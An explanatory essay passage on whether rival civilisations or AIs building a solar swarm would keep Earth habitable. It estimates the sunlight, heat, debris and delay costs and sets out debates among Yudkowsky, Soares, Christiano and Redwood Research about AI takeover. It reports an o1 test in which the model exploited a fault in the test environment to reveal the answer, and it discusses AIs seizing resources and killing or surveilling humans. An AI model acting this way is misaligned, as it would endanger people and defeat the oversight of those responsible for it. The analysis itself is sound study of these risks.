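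Few organisations can compete for the solar system. According to the venture capital firm a16z, which argues for building more and bigger rockets, only 14 launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025. Six were Chinese, four American and four from other countries. The firm adds that in a space war each side would want to stop the other from launching, though it admits that this is controversial because many of these rockets are commercial.

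All this concerns the space around Earth, where satellites serve people on the ground. Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan to run AI computing on solar power in orbit, would still rely on factories on Earth. The growth in the illustration would need factories in space that build more factories from local material.

The timing of a race to settle space probably depends more on when machines can mine, refine and build without human help than on launch capacity. Rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024, and launches are growing by very roughly 30 per cent a year, according to Forethought's debris note, which means they double every 2.6 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. If these weighed as much per square metre as the plan's later collectors, they would weigh about 3,900 tonnes in total, or roughly two years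 of launches at the 2024 rate. Mercury is much harder to reach than orbit, and this figure leaves out all the mining and manufacturing equipment, but the first shipment is still small enough that launch capacity may not be the main obstacle.

### Why humans might keep control anyway

Humans would be in a much stronger position if they owned a large share of the expansion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the humans alive at the time should control perhaps 10 per cent of all accessible resources and wealth, spread widely among them. They propose this as fair and do not predict that it will happen. After ten years in the illustration, a 10 per cent holding would be worth about a hundred times Earth's whole economy.

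Humans might find it difficult to keep their share of wealth. If digital minds reinvested everything and doubled their holdings every year, while humans spent enough to slow the growth of their own holdings by a tenth, the ratio of human holdings to digital minds' holdings would halve every ten years. After a century, it would be about a thousandth of what it was at the start.

A more serious risk is that someone would take the holdings. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as they have in history, but at digital speed, a person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. Suppose property faces one such upheaval per century, and digital societies move a thousand times faster than human ones. An upheaval would then occur roughly every five weeks, or 800 times in an 80-year life. Even if owners had a 99 per cent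 chance of keeping their property each time, only about one in 3,000 would still have it after 80 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bostrom and Shulman think humans would need an extremely stable peace. Much of the humans' wealth might also consist of digital minds and their hardware, which a hacker could seize undamaged.

Rivals might also keep one another in check. If several competitors grew at similar rates, none could dominate, and each might defend Earth to stop another from gaining a base there. States that saw a rival pulling ahead could act while they were still strong enough to stop it, but that might mean a war on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a leading power may attack a rival that is about to overtake it.

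A balance of power between competitors might not protect those caught between them. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland. A balance between states also would not guarantee human control if they all relied on digital minds to run their governments and armies.

Ruling a planet from space may also be harder than the difference in size suggests. Bowen (2020) proposes in *War in Space* that command of space does not equate to command of Earth. But he also treats power in space as closely connected to Earth, which a self-sufficient space economy would not be. An economy a million times larger than Earth's could probably destroy whatever on Earth it could not govern.

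The best reason for hope is that a dominant society might have very little to gain from taking Earth. In the illustration, seizing everything on Earth after ten years would add as much to the society's economy as about twelve hours of ordinary growth. After twenty years, it would add as much as 43 seconds of growth. Greed would then be a weak motive for conquest, but conquest might take equally little effort.

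Fear could be a stronger motive, because humans who remained free to build new digital minds and launch new spacecraft could create a rival. If several powers were still competing for the Sun, each would have a reason to watch what people on Earth were building, and perhaps to decide what they were allowed to build. A society that already held all the sunlight and could defend it would have the same reason if a newcomer might invent something better. Otherwise, it might not worry about a rival that started late.

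## What it would cost to keep Earth habitable

Any competitor that built a swarm could keep Earth habitable by giving up a little sunlight, controlling where its waste heat went, and leaving some material alone. The size of each sacrifice can be roughly estimated from physics, whatever the competitor wants. Giving up the sunlight would be a very small sacrifice, but controlling the waste heat could be a much larger one.

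### The gap in the swarm

Earth needs only the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output that already falls on it. If the Sun were a point of light, a swarm at Mercury's distance could let this through a round hole with a radius of about 2,470 kilometres. The hole would have to follow Earth around its orbit. To avoid moving it, builders could leave a permanent clear band in line with Earth's whole orbit. The band would have to extend 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ radians (Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun) on each side of Earth's orbital plane. A band that extends an angle θ on each side of a sphere's equator covers a fraction sin θ of the surface, so this one would cover 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, over 90,000 times as much as the hole.

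Either gap would leave Earth almost dark, though both figures appear in online discussions of this question. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so through a gap this narrow we would see only a small part of it. The band would let through less than 1 per cent of our normal sunlight, and the hole about one part in 30,000.

For the whole face of the Sun to shine on the whole Earth, the gap in the swarm must contain every straight line between them. Those lines fill a cone that narrows from the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres, to Earth's. At Mercury's distance, the cone's radius is about 429,000 kilometres. A hole of that radius covers 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a band of that half-width covers 0.74 per cent. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, so a competitor could recover it with more collectors farther out. A swarm just inside Earth's orbit could have a much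 narrower gap, but it would need more than six times the collector area of one at Mercury's distance.

Another problem with the permanent band is that orbiting collectors could not stay out of it. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses Earth's orbital plane twice on each lap. Only collectors that hovered on the pressure of sunlight could stay clear of the band, and these could weigh no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre. The collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

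A simpler solution is for collectors to turn edge-on whenever they pass in front of the Sun as seen from Earth. At Mercury's distance, a collector in Earth's orbital plane would have to do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days, and most collectors on tilted orbits would do it much less often. On average, the swarm would lose the same fraction of its output as with the moving hole, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

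### Heat from the collectors

A collector must release nearly all the solar energy it absorbs as heat, or it would keep getting hotter. Even the energy that runs a computer ends up as heat. For a complete swarm, *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) sets the infrared output equal to the star's luminosity. A larger swarm is cooler, since its temperature falls with the square root of its radius, but it gives off the same total heat. Moving the collectors closer to the Sun or farther out would therefore not change the heat reaching Earth, as long as they stayed inside Earth's orbit.

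With a suitable gap in the swarm, Earth would receive the swarm's infrared as well as its normal sunlight. Sunlight delivers about 341 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's whole surface. If a swarm captured a fraction f of the Sun's light and radiated it evenly in all directions, it would add 341f watts per square metre, so a complete swarm would double the energy arriving at Earth.

A formula for the effect of industrial heat on a planet gives a rough idea of the warming. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the temperature rise ΔT as

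ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

where Q is the added heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3), and T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 K. The K stands for kelvin, and a rise of 1 K is the same as a rise of 1 °C. Putting the swarm's infrared into the formula gives these results:

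| Share of the Sun's light captured | Added heat per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3.4 watts | 1 K |
| 10 per cent | 34 watts | 10 K |
| 50 per cent | 170 watts | 42 K |
| 100 per cent | 341 watts | 72 K |

The formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 K could collapse global biodiversity, and that a rise of 12 K could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Under the formula, a swarm that captured 6 per cent of the Sun's light would warm Earth by about 6 K.

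If sunlight rose above a certain level, water vapour would trap so much heat that Earth's surface would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, put the threshold at about 375 watts per square metre, 10 per cent above the present level. They used a three-dimensional climate model, which can include the dry subtropical regions where heat escapes more easily. In their simulations, land surfaces can reach about 100 °C before the runaway begins, so the heat would endanger people long before it threatened the oceans.

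Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of a swarm's infrared, so only about 24 watts per square metre of infrared would match the extra sunlight in this threshold. A swarm that radiated evenly would supply that much by capturing 7 per cent of the Sun's light. This comparison is rough because the atmosphere would absorb the infrared higher up than it absorbs sunlight.

Estimates of the threshold also vary. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) cites a one-dimensional model in which 1.5 per cent more sunlight begins a slower loss of water to space, and a three-dimensional model in which this takes 12.5 or 19 per cent, depending on the definition. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) cites estimates for the runaway of 41 per cent from 1993 and 10.7 per cent from 2013, and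 notes that clouds might prevent a runaway. A complete swarm would add 100 per cent, which is more than any of these estimates.

### Swarms designed to spare Earth

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, the physicist Ian Marius Peters (2025) finds that a swarm of solar panels around the Sun could stay cool enough to work well and let life on Earth persist only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit. Panels there would not shade Earth, but they would radiate some of their heat back inwards. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports his finding that a complete swarm of this kind would make Earth 140 K hotter.

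Peters's compromise is a partial swarm of solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 per cent of the sphere at that distance. It would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would also need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The low warming presumably depends on panels that radiate mostly outwards. If they radiated equally from both faces, Earth would warm by about 8 K, based on a simple energy balance. Peters acknowledges that even the smaller warming would require some way of controlling Earth's temperature.

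A competitor that wants all the sunlight would give up 96 per cent of the Sun's power by building only the partial swarm. It would give up much less by directing the swarm's heat away from Earth. A flat plate radiates almost nothing edge-on, so radiators parallel to Earth's orbital plane could send their heat north and south, where it would miss Earth. Collectors on either side of the plane would radiate only away from it. To keep the warming below 1 K, a complete swarm would have to cut the infrared reaching Earth to 1 per cent of what it would be if the swarm radiated evenly in all directions.

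These radiators need extra material. A collector has to face the Sun, so in a swarm inside Earth's orbit, the back of a collector near the orbital plane would radiate heat towards Earth's orbit. The builders would have to insulate the back and carry the heat to a separate panel.

Shading Earth would make up for the infrared from a small swarm but not from a complete one. Earth now absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, so the complete swarm's 341 watts of infrared would be too much even if no sunlight reached the planet.

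### How the sunlight would fail during construction

If the builders left no gap in the swarm, people on Earth might notice very little for most of the construction. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collector area doubles about every eight months on average, so the swarm stays small until very near the end. If the collectors were spread evenly, Earth would be losing about 0.003 per cent of its sunlight ten years before completion, 1.6 per cent four years before, 12.5 per cent two years before and 35 per cent one year before.

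An analysis published online in 2026 gives much the same timing. Over a 31-year build, sunlight stays almost unchanged through year 27, is down by a few per cent in year 28, and falls mostly in the last two or three years. The shape of this decline is right, but the dates are probably about five years too early, because the last batch of material lifted off Mercury takes that long to become working collectors.

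According to the same analysis, Earth's surface would freeze within months of losing sunlight, and the oceans would freeze over centuries. This is correct only if the swarm also sends its heat away from Earth. The plan turns a third of the captured light into useful energy. If spacecraft launches carried all of that energy away and the collectors radiated the rest evenly, Earth would absorb about 227 watts of infrared per square metre, nearly as much energy as it absorbs from sunlight today. Earth might stay fairly warm, but the food supply would still collapse because plants cannot live on infrared.

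### Industry on the ground

Earth could also overheat before anyone built a large swarm. Balbi and Lingam calculate that human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet. In their formula, warming of 1 K requires about 3.3 watts per square metre, roughly 80 times the present amount, and warming of 6 K requires about 20 watts, or 500 times. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass the 1 K level in less than seven years and the 6 K level in nine. At 1 per cent annual growth, it would take over 600 years to reach the 6 K level.

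Clean energy does not solve the problem of waste heat, because fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they warm the planet only by absorbing light that it would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam estimate that they add at most about 30 per cent as much heat for the same power. But they can never collect more than the sunlight that reaches Earth.

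Balbi and Lingam suggest that a civilisation could continue to grow by moving its energy use into space. This would benefit industry as well as people, because factories in space can add radiators as they expand, while those on Earth all have to lose their heat through the same atmosphere. Earth would also run short of fuel. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day.

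Digital minds would therefore have good reason to move heavy industry off Earth eventually, but perhaps not soon enough for humans. Machines can work at temperatures that would kill people, so a competitor might keep expanding on Earth long after the heat had become dangerous. Keeping Earth habitable would require moving industry while energy use was still below about 100 times today's level, even if factories in space were not yet ready to replace those on the ground.

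### Debris and upkeep

A swarm needs constant guidance to prevent a runaway chain of collisions like the one debris could cause in Earth orbit. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) estimates the effect on a complete swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun. Each collector would at first be hit about once every two months, but the fragments would multiply so fast that they could grind the whole swarm to dust in two or three days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) says such a swarm "would immediately self-destruct" if its builders stopped looking after it.

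The dust could be much worse for Earth than the intact swarm. Lacki describes dust surrounding the star until the pressure of starlight blows it away in about one orbital period, which is three months at Mercury's distance. His formula implies that collectors half a millimetre thick, ground into grains a thousandth of a millimetre across, would have hundreds of times the area needed to block all the light, even if the intact swarm had a gap.

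Some of the dust would then reach Earth. If all the material in the Mercury swarm blew away evenly in every direction, Earth would collect 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it, or about 75 billion tonnes. This is about 150 grams for every square metre of Earth's surface, and it would arrive as fine dust at the top of the atmosphere.

Careful builders would give the collectors orbits that do not cross, but Lacki finds that the gravity of planets such as Jupiter and Saturn would still destabilise the swarm within a few million years unless someone kept correcting the orbits. Protecting Earth would therefore require upkeep for as long as the swarm existed, and a war between the swarm's owners could disable its guidance at any time.

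### Earth's rock and the Sun's mass

At first, competitors would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth intact. The Mercury swarm would use material equal to only about 3 per cent of Earth's mass. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, so a competitor looking for rock and metal would do better to start with Mercury and the asteroids.

This protection would weaken once the swarm was complete. Pulling Earth apart takes at least 2.2 × 10³² joules, less than the Sun emits in a week. Earth holds half of the rocky planets' total mass, so a competitor that had already used the others would give up that half by sparing it. How much a competitor would give up therefore depends on how much of the solar system it intends to use.

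Taking material from the Sun would also reduce Earth's sunlight. For stars like the Sun, brightness is roughly proportional to the fourth power of mass. If the removed material left the solar system gradually, the Sun's weaker gravity would also let Earth drift outwards, making its sunlight roughly proportional to the sixth power of the Sun's mass. Removing 1 per cent of that mass would eventually reduce Earth's sunlight by about 6 per cent. Competitors using fusion might need a five-hundredth of the Sun's mass to send craft to every reachable star. Removing that much would reduce Earth's sunlight by about 1.2 per cent, enough to cool Earth by a little under 1 K.

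Mirrors could make up for losses of this size. Even if the Sun went dark, perfectly efficient fusion-powered lamps could replace Earth's sunlight using about 9 million tonnes of hydrogen a year. Anyone able to dismantle a star could easily supply that much, though Earth would still need something massive to orbit.

### From lost sunlight to lost time

In a race, the most important drawback of keeping Earth habitable may be delay. Suppose a swarm takes 30 years to build and every part takes equally long. Leaving a gap in some fraction of the swarm then sets the builders back by the same fraction of 30 years. A swarm with a gap would also need that much longer to collect 30 years' worth of sunlight.

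However, a swarm that doubles every eight months grows fastest at the end, so it could make up a missing fraction much sooner. The table gives both versions. The rows that treat the Sun as a point show smaller gaps, which in reality would leave Earth almost dark.

| Gap at Mercury's distance | Share of the swarm | Delay at a steady pace over 30 years | Delay if the swarm doubles every eight months |
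|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hole, point-like Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Permanent band, point-like Sun | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 hours | 22 minutes |
| Moving hole, real Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Permanent band, real Sun | 0.74 per cent | 81 days | 2.6 days |

This is a calculation, not a forecast. The 0.4-second figure corresponds to the sunlight Earth uses. A competitor could get close to it only by catching nearly all the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth.

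The table also omits everything except the gap, including the radiators that would keep the swarm's heat away from Earth, the early move of industry into space, the control systems and upkeep, and the value of any rock or solar material that the competitor left alone. Some of these could cause much longer delays than the gap. For example, if heat control added 10 per cent to the material in every collector, construction at a steady pace would take three years longer. With a doubling time of eight months, the delay might be only about five weeks, because the swarm would not need the extra equipment until it was capturing around 1 per cent of the Sun's light, some four years before completion. The 10 per cent is invented and nobody knows the real figure, but it probably affects the delay from keeping Earth habitable far more than the sunlight does.

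## Whether competitors in a race would bear that cost

A competitor could keep Earth habitable by giving up very little sunlight and accepting a delay of between minutes and years. It would do this only if it had some reason to and could tolerate falling that far behind.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In Hanson's model of the frontier, colonists who spend resources on anything other than speed eventually fall behind, which seems to rule out generosity. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that the universe is too small for this to matter much. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman concluded that the Locusts would have almost no advantage.

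His reason is that the Eudaimonians can race at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then use their resources to create happy lives. Until then, their probes behave like the Locusts' probes but carry one extra instruction about what to do at the end. A probe already needs an AI to run it, a huge store of astronomical data, and enough technical knowledge to build an industry from raw materials. Shulman supposes that the instruction might add a billionth to this information, which accounts for only a small part of the probe's mass and construction time. The instruction might then slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind a Locust probe.

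At close to light speed, that is a lag of less than four days. If the first to arrive takes everything, four days could in principle determine who owns a galaxy, but only if the race were otherwise tied. Shulman expects chance to matter far more, because probes will hit debris or suffer radiation from exploding stars, and some will have to cross slightly wider gaps between stars than others.

In an infinite universe, even this lag would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians, who would be a trillion light-years behind after a journey of a trillion trillion light-years. But cosmic expansion limits any journey that starts now to about 16.5 billion light-years. If the two civilisations began ten light-years apart, the Eudaimonians would have to be slower by one part in 1.65 billion to fall ten light-years behind over that distance.

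Selection also needs variation, which in living things comes from copying errors. Computers can prevent most such errors by comparing several copies of their data. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place. If a probe keeps three independent copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 10¹⁷. The Eudaimonians' descendants could therefore still be following their original instruction at the end of the race.

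Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn some of the cosmic commons too. Early on, they might use up whole solar systems for a slight gain in speed, if this gained them more room for happy lives than it destroyed. They would gain less from such sacrifices as empty space ran out, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases.

Hanson replied that a group with a large share of the frontier at the start could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. But it would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and it could use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. This would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". One answer in the same discussion was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. A more sceptical participant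 pointed out that the Eudaimonians would also need to defend their oases using few resources. And someone would have to launch such probes without gaining anything personally.

### Why an instruction to spare Earth is different

An instruction to spare Earth would take up no more room in a probe than one to create happy lives, but it would have to take effect earlier. The Eudaimonians lose almost nothing because their instruction has no effect until the race is over. Until then they behave like Locusts, which might strip the home system first if they set out from the Sun. An instruction to spare Earth has to take effect before the first launch, because nobody can give the planet back to people who have already died. A competitor that followed it would have to move heavy industry off Earth within the first few years of rapid growth, then control the heat from its swarm for as long as the swarm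 existed.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the delay from keeping humans alive is probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, which is consistent with the rate at which cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach.

However, this is the competitors' combined loss. A competitor that slows down while its rivals do not could lose much more. The table compares a civilisation without rivals with one of two equal competitors, each building a swarm that doubles every eight months, the average rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. The last column gives the delayed competitor's final share of the Sun's light.

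| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost, with no rivals | Share of sunlight, with one equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 per cent |
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 49.9 per cent |
| 1 week | 1 in 260 billion | 49.5 per cent |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 47.8 per cent |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 26 per cent |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 4 per cent |

A lone civilisation that delayed by a month would lose about a quarter of one galaxy. In the race, a competitor that delayed by a month would lose over 4 per cent of the sunlight it could have had. It could probably survive that, but after a three-year delay it would have little influence over what happened next. With an invented figure of 10 per cent extra material for heat control, the delay ranged from five weeks to three years. Whether a competitor could spare Earth and still keep its influence may therefore depend on engineering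 details that nobody knows yet. If the first to finish a swarm could destroy the other, even a day's delay might be too long.

Hanson's point about self-control is also stronger here, because a competitor that spares Earth has to accept a real disadvantage while its rivals are close enough to exploit it, whereas the Eudaimonians need the patience to wait for something they want. Accidental copying errors matter less, since turning Mercury into a swarm takes only about seven of the plan's five-year cycles, while a frontier might pass through thousands of generations. But comparing copies does not prevent deliberate changes, and a competitor that was losing could delete the instruction.

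People made similar points in an online debate about whether AIs might be slightly kind. Some argued that competition would gradually eliminate any slight concern for humans, because AI systems without it would be better at seizing resources and build more successors. Others replied that an AI with a slight concern could still do whatever the race required and act on its concern later. This is essentially Shulman's argument, and it fails for Earth in the same way. If rivals boiled the oceans during the race, keeping people alive would require enormous shelters, and a defender of the second view admitted that a very slight concern might not be enough for an AI to provide them.

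Competitors could also save humans without preserving Earth. Redwood Research thinks that keeping humans in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth of the total. A competitor that cared only slightly about humans might choose one of these options.

### Why indifference could be enough

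Most of the argument about motives concerns AI that lacks the aims its makers intended it to have. A state or firm whose leaders still controlled their AI would probably want Earth to stay habitable, at least while those leaders lived there, but an AI acting for itself might have no reason to want this.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against the simplest form of the departure view, that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people) will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77.18. The fact that Arnault could give you that amount without noticing does not mean he will.

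Critics answered that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. One critic thought humans would be more like the founder of a tiny company who asks for a $77 pension after a billionaire seizes the company, since they would be asking to keep something they already had. This comparison makes the request more sympathetic, but that helps only if the billionaire is capable of sympathy.

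Yudkowsky says he means only that a powerful mind will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it does not share. He adds that if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before paying for three billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

Humans might hope to buy their sunlight instead. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

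The calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist, and does not consider whether Freedonia could do even better by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky gives the examples of horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars had made them worth less than their hay, and of Native Americans, whose land Europeans took although they could have traded peacefully. Humans could get their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make itself with the same light.

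Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one superintelligence to want all the sunlight. He expects this because AI companies train their systems to persist with hard problems. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it had to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found another fault that gave it control of the test's software, and restarted the program with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky argues that a company whose AI settled for less would build a more ambitious one, and that even a lazy AI might create energetic successors to do its work.

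This evidence is limited because o1 was persistent in solving a task people had given it, which is very different from wanting to own the Sun. But in a race with many competitors, only one would need to be that ambitious.

Yudkowsky's colleague Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives further reasons why an AI with no interest in humans would destroy them. It could take the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than the AI used in collecting it. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

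If that were true everywhere on Earth, the biosphere would hold as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.4 thousandths of a second. This would be nothing to the owner of a finished swarm. But it would equal a few hundred years of humanity's present power use, so it might tempt a competitor that was just starting. (The true figure is probably much lower, because oceans cover most of Earth and contain little living matter per square metre.)

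Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them. Shulman replied in the comments that assigning several AI police to each person would take few resources, even compared with feeding that person. If he is right, a dominant AI would have less reason to kill anyone, but people under that much supervision would not control Earth.

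### How little concern might be enough to save it

Shulman mostly agreed with a reply from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted Soares to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He thought climate damage from rapid industrial growth was a much more important danger than a swarm around the Sun, and guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year.

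He argued that when so little is at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people already spend much more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they hardly care about, and on respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if it expected a reward. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, then give resources to those that behaved kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind. Redwood Research adds that an AI might trade with aliens it met later, if any of them cared whether humans had survived.

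Soares accepts that an AI might store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he counts this as death. He has dismissed one of the more abstract arguments for cooperation with distant civilisations as "mumbojumbo". Even if such trades worked, they would save Earth only if the buyers specifically wanted humans to live there.

An inequality makes the disagreement clearer. A competitor that knows its own interests will spare Earth if

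k + p + f > g

where all four quantities are shares of its resources:

- g is what it would gain by not sparing Earth.
- k is how much it would give up so that humans could keep Earth.
- p is what it expects others to pay it for sparing Earth.
- f is what it would lose in taking Earth by force.

Yudkowsky puts g at only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but that is enough for an AI not to spare humans if k, p and f are all zero. Christiano agrees that an AI with no reason to spare humans would not spare them, but he doubts that k and p would both be smaller than a billionth.

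Much of their disagreement about k is over whether concern for humans is an arbitrary goal. In Yudkowsky's example of random spending, humans are one of countless possible beneficiaries. Christiano thinks an AI would be much more likely to care about the civilisation that created it than about something random, because it would have dealt with that civilisation from the beginning. He also expects AIs to have messy preferences, so concern for humans could arise in many ways. As evidence, he notes that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness resulted from a long series of accidents that AI training would not repeat. Soares argues that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it exactly the aims its makers intended.

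Soares and Christiano also disagree about what an AI that cared slightly about humans would do. Soares expects it to replace humans with something it liked better, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Christiano replied in another exchange that people whose help is unwelcome usually try to help in some other way.

A third difficulty is that other motives could outweigh a slight concern for humans. Christiano himself says an AI might want to turn Earth into a giant data centre, or might dislike humans. Critics of his argument compare this to how people treat animals, devoting some resources to their welfare but many more to producing meat.

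The few published probabilities are personal judgements. Redwood Research gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had taken power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Together these imply a chance of about 70 per cent that the motive would exist and be enough. A reader of the notes put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would reduce the combined figure to around 10 per cent. All these estimates assume that AIs already hold effectively all the power, so humans would have lost control of Earth even in the hopeful cases.

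### What a thousand competitors would do

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He points out that developing a couple of days faster would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but could win one of them a much larger share of the resources.

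In the two-swarm illustration, a two-day lead raises a competitor's share only from 50 to 50.14 per cent. Christiano's point therefore holds only in a contest where small advantages compound, such as a war. There, g might rise from a billionth of a competitor's resources to most of them, so a slight concern would no longer be enough. If Soares is right that one AI would win quickly, competition would matter less, and Earth's future would depend mainly on that AI's goals.

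With many competitors, it is also more likely that some would be unusually ruthless and others unusually protective. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of leaving Earth alone. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If one exception is enough to ruin Earth, humans would almost certainly lose it.

Now suppose instead that each competitor has only a 1 per cent chance of being willing to protect Earth, and one protector is enough. The chance that nobody protects Earth is also 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so humans will almost certainly keep it. The figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way for other numbers of competitors:

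| Competitors | All leave Earth alone, at 99 per cent each | At least one protects Earth, at 1 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 per cent | 99.996 per cent |

Both assumptions about motives could hold at once. Among 1,000 competitors there would then be about ten attackers, ten protectors and 980 that did neither. The outcome would depend on how many attackers a protector could stop. If all the competitors are equally strong and protectors win any even contest, the chances are roughly as follows:

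| Strength of defence | Chance that humans keep Earth |
|---|---|
| One protector stops any number of attackers | 99.996 per cent |
| One protector stops three attackers | 99 per cent |
| One protector stops one attacker | A little over 50 per cent |
| Three protectors are needed to stop one attacker | 2 per cent |
| No number of protectors can stop one attacker | 0.004 per cent |

The motives are the same in every row, so whether humans keep Earth depends on whether defence beats attack. Defenders here would not have the interstellar distance that helps them in Hanson's model. Protecting Earth could be harder than protecting a colony, because attackers could threaten its sunlight and climate as well as attack it directly. A battle near the Sun could also turn a swarm to dust, so protectors might harm Earth even if they won.

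The competitors might also not be independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one AI and behaved identically, the chance that they would all leave Earth alone would be 99 per cent, and the chance that any would protect it would be only 1 per cent. Even competitors from different makers might have had similar training, and adding more of them would then change the odds much less than the first table suggests.

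Competitors might also leave the work of protecting Earth to one another. Suppose every competitor wants Earth to survive, but protecting it would use resources that each values half as much as Earth's survival. If they decide separately and all follow the same strategy, each will protect Earth with a probability that makes the others indifferent between protecting it and not. The chance that nobody protects it is 25 per cent with two competitors and almost 50 per cent with 1,000.

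However, a single careless competitor would not always be enough to ruin Earth, because some harm depends on how much of the swarm the careless competitors own. If the 1,000 competitors owned equal shares, and ten of them left a gap for Earth's sunlight but ignored the heat from their collectors, their 1 per cent of the swarm would warm Earth by about 1 K.

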